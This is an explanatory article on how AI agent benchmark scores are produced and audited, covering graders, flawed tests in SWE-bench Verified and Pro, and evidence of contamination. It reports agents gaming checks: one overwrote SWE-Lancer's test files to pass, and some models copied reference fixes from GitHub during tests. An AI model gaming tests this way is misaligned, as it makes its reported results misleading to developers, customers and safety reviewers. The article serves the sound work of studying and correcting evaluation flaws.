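# Why no independent body validates AI agent benchmark scores, and how contamination and reward hacking distort them

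## How agent benchmarks are built, graded and published

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a job in steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Given a bug to fix, it opens files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for example, contains 369 jobs on a desktop computer, one of which is to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser. When an AI company releases a new model, it usually announces the model's pass rate (the share of tasks it passed) on a dozen or more benchmarks, alongside its competitors' figures. Most of these scores are self-reported, meaning that the company that built the model also ran the test.

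A model on its own only produces output such as text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes and limits how often it can retry. The harness greatly affects the score. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 coding tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). A published score therefore measures the model and harness together, even when the announcement names only the model.

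The grader determines whether an attempt passed. It can be a set of software tests, a script or a second model acting as judge. The transcript is the step-by-step record of one run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. Its transcript may end with a statement that the flight is booked, while the grader checks the airline's database for a reservation. Graders of this kind do not use the transcript, so the score does not show how the agent reached the result. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe developers who see a benchmark score move by a few points without knowing why.

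Contamination is a model's exposure to a benchmark's tasks or answers, either in training or through the web during the test. For example, a coding model may have been trained on a human programmer's fix for a bug that it is later asked to fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam, which gives them an advantage over other students even if they don't memorise the answers. Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the intended task. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that an agent could pass every test in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the test files. The pass rate counts whatever the grader accepted, so it doesn't reveal either problem. The solve rate, the share of tasks solved without cheating, may be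 lower, and measuring it takes more work than running the grader.

### One SWE-bench task from start to finish

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, which became the standard coding benchmark, from work that programmers had already finished on GitHub, a website for storing and discussing shared code. Users report bugs or request features there in posts called issues, and programmers respond by proposing code changes in pull requests. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. It then ran each candidate's tests before and after the fix, and discarded the candidate if no test went from failing to passing. It also dropped tasks whose tests called functions that the fix had introduced, since nobody could guess their names from the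 issue. This left 2,294 tasks.

One of them, sphinx-8713, comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The issue reports that a Sphinx extension formats the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting is on. A script splits the old pull request so that changes to test files become the hidden tests and all other changes become the gold patch, the human-written reference solution. The model receives the issue text and the repository (the project's full code) as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests or the gold patch. The team also removed any discussion posted after work on the fix began, because it might give away the solution.

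The model returns a patch, a file listing which lines to change. The grader applies it to a clean copy of the old repository and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests, also called regression tests, already pass on the old code and check that the patch has not broken anything else. Every test in both groups has to pass.

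A model called SWE-Llama came close to solving the task sphinx-8713. It edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, whereas the gold patch checks the setting first. One hidden test builds the documentation with the setting off. That test failed, so the attempt scored zero, as an empty patch would have.

Most tasks require a small change to a very large codebase. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the repository has 438,000 lines of code, and the gold patch edits about 33 lines. In 2023, the best-performing model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, but it had no tools and read files that a search program picked for it.

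The grader checks only what the code does, so a patch may differ completely from the human one and still pass. But nobody examines what the tests leave out. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledged that passing tests do not guarantee reliable code and that model-written patches were often less thorough than human ones.

### From 1,699 tasks to 500

By August 2024 the top agents on SWE-bench scored about 20%, and OpenAI suspected that flaws in the tasks were partly responsible. Some issues were too vague to act on, and some tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team hired 93 developers who knew Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. A task was removed if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or flagged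 another major problem.

Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issue descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and many tasks had both problems. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving roughly 540. From these it kept as many as it could of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, chose the rest at random, and published 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI conceded that the process probably removed some good tasks, which seems acceptable given the added confidence in the rest.

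GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 16% on the original benchmark with the best available harness and 33.2% on Verified. Some of the increase could come from an easier mix of tasks, since 196 of the 500 Verified tasks take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 take more than an hour. But OpenAI also found gains among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the filter had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

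"Verified" in the benchmark's name means that three developers judged the task clear and its tests fair to a correct answer, not that anyone has verified a score. The reviewers did not rate whether the tests would let a wrong answer through, though they could mention it in a free-text box. The focus on fairness to correct answers fits OpenAI's worry at the time about underestimating its models.

### Scripts, answer keys and judging models

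Few kinds of work come with a ready-made set of tests, so other benchmarks need other graders. In OSWorld each task starts from a saved snapshot of a simulated computer. The agent sees screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard, and when it stops, a script written for that task inspects what it has left behind: a spreadsheet, a configuration file, the browser's list of cookies. Xie and colleagues needed 134 different checking functions to cover their 369 tasks. *OS-Omni* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same type, writes the rule as

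$$R(\tau) = g(s_T)$$

where $\tau$ is the whole run, $s_T$ is the state of the computer at the end and $g$ is the checking script. Everything that happened before the end drops out of the formula. An agent that found an unusual but legitimate way to do the job loses nothing by it, and neither does one that took an illegitimate way to the same final state.

Even a simple grading script leaves open how to count partial success. OSWorld can award a fraction of a point for a partly finished task. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) instead counts a task as a success whenever the checker returns a positive signal, so the same half-finished task may earn half a point in one paper and a full pass in another.

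When a task's result is a fact rather than a change to a computer's state, the grader can compare text. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that take several steps to research but have one short answer. One is how many patients a particular clinical trial on acne enrolled, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The answer is 90, and the grader accepts only a near-exact match after tidying up the format. The team published all the questions but held back the answers to 300 of them so that agents on the public leaderboard could not look them up.

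Exact matching fails when a correct answer can be written in many ways. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of shops, forums and similar sites, grades text answers in three ways: an exact match, a check that the answer contains a required phrase, and a language model that judges whether two answers mean the same. (For actions such as placing an order, a program checks the site's database.) The judging model can recognise "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes" as the same duration. It can also be wrong, and ddkang describes WebArena accepting "45 + 8 minutes" when the correct answer was 63.

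Models now judge answers on many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests many developers' models, uses a model it calls an "Equality Checker" to check some open answers, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test of web research, has each model grade its own answers against the key. Substituting other judges changed overall scores by at most 0.80 percentage points, presumably because the answers are short and leave little room for leniency. That result is weak evidence of how well a model would judge a ten-page research report. For work like that, Anthropic advises developers to check model judges often against human experts.

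### From test run to launch announcement

Producing a public benchmark score involves writing the tasks, choosing the settings, running the agent and publishing the result. One academic team did all of this for the original SWE-bench, mostly testing other people's models. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI organised the task review, set the rule for discarding tasks, helped build the new software for running the tests, ran its own GPT-4o and announced the score. There were real safeguards, since members of the SWE-bench team were co-authors and OpenAI released both the tasks and the reviewers' labels, letting anyone with the computing budget repeat the exercise. Removing impossible tasks also helps every developer's model. Still, OpenAI had the most influence over a benchmark on which it was testing its own model.

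OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with rivals from Anthropic and Google on several dozen tests. OpenAI ran its own models in its research environment or through its developer interface, and notes that the results may differ slightly from what ChatGPT users get. Each score is the highest achieved at any level of effort, meaning the amount of computing spent on working out an answer. For ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles written by an outside foundation, OpenAI used its own harness and changed two settings. OpenAI also created "Internal Database Migration Tasks", a benchmark on which Astra scored 63.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.8%.

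None of this shows that the numbers are inflated. In the same table, OpenAI reports that Astra trails Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and on the Artificial Analysis index. Its footnotes also disclose many of the choices described here. But those choices matter, and OpenAI, which made them, has a stake in the outcome.

An agent's benchmark score depends on how many attempts it is allowed and how they are counted. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of passing a task on each independent attempt. If it makes three attempts, it passes all of them with probability $0.75^3 \approx 42\%$ and at least one with probability $1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%$. An honest report could give 42%, 75% or 98%, depending on what the user needs. On SRE-Bench, a test of software reverse engineering, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

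An agent's score also depends on the model's effort setting. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project in which researchers run the agents themselves, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 165 GAIA questions with a single harness. The model scored 56.4% at its ordinary setting and 64.2% at high effort, a larger gap than many of the leads that companies announce.

The competitors' scores in a developer's comparison table often come from a different source than the developer's own scores. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* states that Google ran the Gemini models itself and, unless it noted otherwise, took the other models' scores from their developers' reports. For an earlier model, Google DeepMind calculated some competitors' scores itself where it could find no published ones, according to its *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists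 different labs' scores on one cybersecurity test in a single row, but a footnote says that each lab's score is based on different tasks.

News outlets then republish the scores. In June, R&D World (2026) printed a table that listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, drawing on Anthropic's documents and OpenAI's launch materials. The entry for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on that benchmark is blank; OpenAI had stopped reporting Verified scores in February. The table gives readers little sign that different companies produced its columns under different conditions.

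### What depends on the scores

Companies write these tables partly for customers. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 lists both benchmark results and the price per million tokens (the units of text that models process). Fortune (2025) described the scores in OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.2 as being of interest to enterprise customers. It reported that on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, OpenAI's model scored 70.9%, Anthropic's 59.6% and Google's 53.3%. A large customer can build a private test from its own work. Anthropic says that teams with such tests can evaluate a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. Teams without private tests therefore have an obvious reason to rely on the published tables.

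Investors have even less evidence to judge by, since they mostly cannot try the model on their own work, and they can easily see a lead over competitors in a table of scores. Fortune presented the GPT-5.2 launch in its headline as an attempt to silence concerns that OpenAI was falling behind. It is hard to say how much investment a few extra benchmark points attract.

Companies also use some of these tests to make safety decisions, where an error in either direction does harm. OpenAI built Verified as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, because a model that can do software engineering unaided might also act on its own in unwelcome ways. A score that is too low could lead a company to release a model with too few safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also supports its risk assessment partly with the finding that the model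 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk.

OpenAI's Astra, which the company placed at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. The two scores are not directly comparable, because some of the newer flaws may not allow a full attack. OpenAI also had experts test the model without its production safeguards, and they found that it could break into hardened browsers through previously unknown flaws.

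## Audits of tasks and tests

A score can support decisions like these only if the tasks are solvable and the grader passes the right attempts. Researchers can check both without testing a new model, by reading the tasks, the graders and old attempts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into task validity and outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity if agents with the relevant skill can solve its tasks and agents without it cannot. It has outcome validity if a pass means that the agent did the task. Impossible tasks and tasks with shortcuts violate task validity. A test that passes a wrong patch violates outcome validity.

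The team turned this into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how openly developers report a benchmark's weaknesses. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GAIA, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The developers of eight benchmarks had not acknowledged weaknesses in the design or code.

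The most extreme example is τ-bench, in which the agent handles customer requests for a simulated airline or shop. Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader checks whether the database ends in the right state, which for a refusal means unchanged. An agent that returns an empty reply to every request never changes the database, so it passes all of these tasks. They make up 6% of the retail set and 38% of the airline set, so the do-nothing agent beats an agent based on GPT-4o that scored 35% on the airline set. In a talk in November 2025, Daniel Kang, who co-wrote the checklist, reported that the do-nothing agent also beat one of OpenAI's later reasoning models.

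Zhu and colleagues call this a 38% overestimate of performance. That figure is accurate for an agent that does nothing, but a real agent gains less from the flaw because it bases some of its refusals on the ticket rules.

Errors in other benchmarks both raised and lowered scores. KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics chips, tested each program on random numbers but never varied the shape or memory layout of the data. In one published set of programs, this overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. On OSWorld, website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser, which lowered the leading open-source agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

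Some of these flaws have since been fixed. OSWorld's developers released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in 2025. Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites. Its grader had counted one type of attack as successful whenever the command SLEEP appeared in the database log, whether or not the database had run it. The checklist results are therefore best read as describing the benchmarks as they stood in mid-2025.

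### Correct fixes that fail on SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. In February OpenAI reported that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

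In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of how the original programmer wrote the fix. One of these tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task was to make pylint's diagram-drawing program read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The original programmer put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, although the issue describing the task never mentions it. A patch that reads type hints correctly but uses another name fails with an import error before the tests check anything. The task passed both the SWE-bench team's filter for such functions and the 2024 review.

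In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task did not describe. One task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in the `nthroot_mod` function of sympy, a mathematics library. The task describes only one, in which the function misses zero as a solution, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug and still failed the tests. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

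OpenAI called tests of the pylint type "narrow" and tests of the sympy type "wide". Both types reject correct work, which lowers scores, so "wide" does not mean lenient. OpenAI dropped both labels in its next audit.

OpenAI did not calculate a ceiling, but one follows from its figures. If an agent solves every sound task and fails all 82 flawed ones, it scores

$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} = 83.6\%.$$

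The best score at the time, 80.9%, was close to that, which fits the idea that the tasks had become the obstacle. But Anthropic later reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. An agent with that score fails 22 or 23 tasks, so it must pass about 60 of the 82. Either many of these tasks were merely difficult, or the model had information that the tasks did not supply.

OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that its model kept failing, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to Verified as a whole. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share could be higher because nobody reviewed 362 of its tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, has described Verified's error rate as relatively low.

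In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the issue and tests for all 500 tasks and judge whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer would pass. Both models flagged the tests as too strict in 117 tasks (23%). In one, the issue is that a date-picker crashes when someone enters an enormous year, but the test requires it to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that isn't in the issue. On 206 tasks of known quality from Verified and other SWE-bench sets, the pair flagged 89% of those with over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

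Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and reran 2,186 failed patches from the 30 top-ranked agents, of which 61% now passed. Looser tests let more patches through in any case, so the researchers also had Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, and there 29% passed. The difference is good evidence that many agents had lost points for correct work, but it is a less reliable measure of how many, because Claude was one of the judges and also edited the tests, and a patch may be wrong in exactly the part that the loosened test no longer checks. If all the extra passes were deserved, each agent would gain between 33 and 60 tasks.

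Audits by models have also become cheap enough to run on almost any benchmark. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 50 complex biology tasks for under $15. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. Coding benchmarks had a lower rate than most, at 14.1%, and safety benchmarks had the highest, at 42.2%. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, and at least partly with 91%. The model also flagged the pylint and sympy tasks without searching the web, but it was released two months after OpenAI's post, so the examples might have been in its training data.

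### Wrong fixes that pass

An audit that starts from failed tasks will mostly find tests that are too strict, because tests that are too weak let wrong solutions pass. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) started from the passes instead. They had a model write tests for code that Verified's own tests never ran. The model also wrote plausible but wrong patches, then added tests to catch them. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

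One of their examples involves Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task is to change how Django passes a password to a database program, which accepts only text. The original test uses a text password. Yu and colleagues added a test with a non-text password, and 25 patches that had passed the original test failed the new one because they never converted the password to text. One could object that the new test is itself too strict, because the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention such passwords.

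That risk applies to *SWE-ABS*, which gave the model the gold patch when it wrote the new tests. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the team found added tests tied to details of the gold patch in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them before the main evaluation. Some of these tests may have remained. Earlier estimates of wrong patches that pass were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches from one early agent, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed. It also cites a study of three agents on Verified, in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

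Verified therefore has some tests that are too strict and others that are too weak. Aggarwal and Hu calculated that correcting for the strict tests would raise each agent's score by 7 to 12 percentage points, which is an upper bound. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points under the *SWE-ABS* tests, but that figure may also be too high. The errors from strict and weak tests partly cancel in an agent's total score, but not in the rankings. Correcting for strict tests changed the rank of 28 of the 30 leading agents, and correcting for weak tests changed all 30.

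### The audits of SWE-bench Pro

In the February post OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. Scale AI had tried to prevent disputes like the one over `get_annotation` by having people add a list of requirements to each issue. The day after OpenAI's advice, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random Pro tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common problem was lenient tests. One task asks that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply one. Another task's tests came from a commit with a bug and require the operator "is not one of" to give the same answer as "is one of", so an agent that implements "is not one of" correctly fails.

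In late May 2026 the startup Datacurve released a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, along with its own audit of Pro. Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations on each task three times, and had a language model judge whether the patches solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* gives the results for Pro as 8.5% wrong patches accepted and 24% correct patches rejected, while Datacurve's website gives 8% and 25%. These must be shares of all trials, because they add up to roughly the 32% of trials that Datacurve counted as misgraded, though VentureBeat's wording suggests that the tests rejected 24% of all correct patches. If the judge was right, the share of patches that were correct was about 15 points higher than the share that passed.

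For DeepSWE the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve had an obvious interest in that comparison, but it published the data, and outside checks give the comparison some support. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a model to rate the quality of tests and kept 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks but only 461 of Pro's 731. However, *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 DeepSWE tasks had unclear instructions, which left out a requirement that most of the successful models then skipped.

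OpenAI returned to Pro in July with *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first marked 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In the first review, agents ran the tests and explored the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The engineers formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis but could use it afterwards, so their verdict is not wholly independent of the filter. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures could be too low.

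The two reviews agreed on the type of flaw in 74% of cases. They differed most on tests that check too little, which were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review. Perhaps it is easier to notice that a test rejects a good patch than to imagine a bad patch it would accept. OpenAI has an interest in blaming its models' failures on the tests, but the findings also led it to withdraw advice it had given five months earlier.

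Scale AI then repaired its own benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how models audited the tasks and flagged suspicious ones, and how 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours checking the results. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. The table groups these 480 tasks by main defect.

| Main defect | Tasks | Effect on grading |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or test environment | 247 | Correct work can fail |
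| Tests check something the instructions leave out | 141 | Correct work can fail |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Correct work can fail |
| Tests miss part of the job | 34 | Incomplete work can pass |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | 22 | Task is too easy |
| Other | 21 | No clear direction |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but not all of them were necessarily broken in OpenAI's sense. For 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for instance to stop a crash in an unrelated test from failing a good patch. The 141 tasks with unstated requirements, about 19% of the benchmark, are a fairer comparison with OpenAI's estimate. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 35% of Pro for roughly the same fault, but the researchers had no set of Pro tasks known to be sound to measure false alarms on.

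Most of these audits found more tests that reject correct work than tests that accept bad work. The LessWrong audit is the exception, and part of the difference may come from whether each audit counted lenient tests or actual grading errors. For example, a test that never tries to register a user without an email address is lenient, but it causes a grading error only when an agent omits the check for a missing address, and strong agents may rarely omit it.

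### How agents pass broken tasks

In its July post OpenAI also notes that the best pass rate on Pro had reached 80.3%. It does not combine this with its estimate of broken tasks, but the two figures together have a surprising consequence. If 34.1% of tasks are broken, then 65.9% are sound. Even an agent that passed every sound task would need to pass some broken ones to reach 80.3%:

$$80.3\% - 65.9\% = 14.4\%.$$

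So the agent passed at least 105 or so broken tasks, 14.4% of the total. If only 27.4% of the tasks were broken, as the agent review found, the minimum is about 56 tasks, or 7.7%. The true number is higher if the agent failed any sound tasks.

Weak tests explain some of this, since they make a task too easy to pass. The engineers put about 69 tasks in that group. Even if the agent passed all of them, it also passed at least 36 others whose main flaw should have made passing harder. The same subtraction with the agent review's figures leaves about 26.

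Guesswork could account for part of the remainder, especially since a project's existing code often suggests how a new error message or function name should look. For example, in four tasks that Aggarwal and Hu had classed as sound but their models flagged, the tests accept only one of several choices, such as a fixed order for a list, and nearly every leading agent happens to make that choice. A name like `get_annotation` is harder to guess, although OpenAI concedes that some models might produce it.

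Some tasks with over-strict tests can also still be solved. On average, the 30 leading agents solved 31% of the Verified tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged, compared with 88% of the rest. OpenAI described its flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a strong model might pass some of them honestly. But agents clearly failed some tasks because the instructions left out information they needed. One Pro task involves listing the applications on a Mac, and its test requires the name "Sample" where the instructions seem to call for "Sample.app". No agent had passed it. After Dan and colleagues added a sentence saying to remove the ending, all five systems they tried passed. They examined 27 repairs of this kind. Every agent configuration had previously failed 18 of the tasks, and all the leading systems now solve 15.

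An agent can also pass because it already has the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible, and attributed this to the model having seen the solutions in training. On Pro, agents could look the solutions up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. Dan and colleagues saw one leading model copy reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. That difference of 114 could account for the whole 105, although there is no evidence that the same model or the same tasks were involved.

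Reading the tasks and tests cannot show how much each explanation contributes, because a patch that uses the name `get_annotation` looks the same whether the model inferred the name or remembered it. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models to supply such unstated details from the issue text, once with the project's code and once without it. A model that produces the name without seeing pylint's code cannot have inferred it from the project's conventions.

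## Evidence that models have seen the answers

A model that produces a name like `get_annotation` without working it out may have seen the fix in training or found it on the web during the test. Web searches appear in the transcript, so anyone who has it can check for them. Exposure in training rarely leaves such a record, so researchers have to search the training data or infer the exposure from what the model can do.

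### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to look for the benchmark in the training data, which usually only the model's developer can do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes three filters applied before training. The first removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. The second, for longer tasks, compared documents with benchmarks in runs of 20 tokens and removed those with more than 40% overlap. The third removed documents containing a canary string, an arbitrary sequence of characters that benchmark developers put in their files so that AI companies can find and exclude them.

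All three filters can miss an altered copy, as Anthropic found with AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest. One question asks for a probability as a fraction and then for the sum of the numerator and denominator. Opus 4.5 made a mistake and arrived at 27,903/32,768. Those numbers add up to 60,671, but the model wrote that they add up to 237, which is the correct answer to the question. Anthropic then discovered that rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers had remained in the training data. When Opus 4.6 later scored 99.79% on the contest, Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated the result.

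A text search can prove that a document was in the training data, but not that the model learned anything from it. A search that finds nothing rules out only close copies. Canary strings work only if everyone who republishes a task keeps the string, and the original GitHub pages from which SWE-bench took its tasks don't contain them. A model that can recite a canary has almost certainly seen a file that contained it, but perhaps not one with the answers.

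Outsiders can search only the few training sets that are public. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites a study which found that 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified had leaked into the public training data of one model, StarCoder. For other models, outsiders can at most check whether the model's developer could have collected the answers. *AgentSeal*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro, searches public code sources for the tasks and their gold patches, but its developers state that a match does not prove memorisation.

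### OpenAI's memory probe

Researchers who cannot see a model's training data can prompt the model to test whether it has seen the answers. OpenAI did this for the February 2026 post in which it abandoned SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI chose these three to avoid reasoning models, and acknowledged that they probably differ in capability.

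GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to get the tested model to reveal what it had memorized. It could change the instructions, rephrase its questions and write the opening words of the tested model's reply. After each turn, a judging model rated the contamination from "none" to "strong", based on how much task-specific information the reply added beyond the prompt, and GPT-5 could then adjust its approach.

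In one of the tasks, django-11099, a username check wrongly accepts names that end in a line break. The gold patch fixes this by changing the ending of two search patterns from `$` to `\Z`. GPT-5 prompted Gemini 3 Flash for the task's description and patch, supplying only the task's ID. Gemini's reply had the right file, both changes and the right line numbers. A good programmer could guess the change from a description of the bug, but not the line numbers, so Gemini must have seen the fix or something very close to it.

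The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. Opus quoted several lines from astropy, an astronomy library, including a comment word for word. But the gold patch only deletes those lines. They were already in the old code, so Opus could have learned them from astropy without seeing the fix.

GPT-5 had the answers, so its questions could reveal them. A second judge therefore checked every conversation rated "strong" for leaked hints, and OpenAI reviewed the published transcripts by hand. The GPT-5.2 transcript contains such a hint. The task, django-11451, is to stop Django's login code from querying the database when there is no username, and GPT-5's prompt included most of that description. GPT-5.2 replied with a patch that returns early if the username or the password is missing. The hint reveals the username check, so only the password check is evidence of memorization.

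OpenAI describes this reply as the exact gold patch. The two added lines match, but GPT-5.2 put them before the code where Django looks for the username under a different field name. On a site that uses another field name, the patch would stop people from logging in. GPT-5.2 had labelled the patch approximate, and it might well have put the lines in the right place if it had been given the code. Still, a model can recall a fix and produce a patch that doesn't work.

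GPT-5.2 had solved django-14725, one of the supposedly near-impossible tasks. Its tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on the task included the guess that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django's release notes date it to 4.1. This information could have come from training on the release notes rather than on SWE-bench, and a filter that removes documents resembling the benchmark would probably have kept them. A programmer who had used Django 4.1 might also know about the parameter, but the task is set before that version came out.

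The post does not give the number of tasks rated "strong". It reports that, for certain tasks, every model reproduced the gold patch or details of the task description word for word. OpenAI also ran the probe on SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports counts from a similar test run by human experts. The experts showed a model the task's ID and a small part of the issue, added more of the issue each round, and checked each reply for details that weren't in the prompt. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of Verified tasks. That figure includes replies that only named the right file or function, which could have been informed guesses. The models recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18% of tasks.

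Other researchers look for signs of memorisation in how a model solves a task. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) repeats a task in separate sessions. A memorised answer should come out the same each time, but so will the answer to an easy task with one obvious fix. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, compared patches written by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 with its gold patches and found too little overlap for the models to have copied them from memory. Its developers add that this does not prove there was no contamination.

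OpenAI concluded from its probe that higher scores on Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, but the recalled patches do not establish that. A model that remembers the username fix could probably have written it anyway, in which case the memory added nothing to its score. Memory could also help a model that cannot recite a patch, since it may still remember which file to open.

### Finding the bug without the code

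Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested for that kind of memory. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a project and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 did best, naming a correct file in 76% of Verified tasks. Some issues reveal the answer by mentioning a file, so the researchers also calculated results without those issues. The table shows these results for o3.

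| Source of the tasks | o3 names a correct file |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% |
| Original SWE-bench, outside Verified | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 50% |
| Seven other popular projects | 47% |

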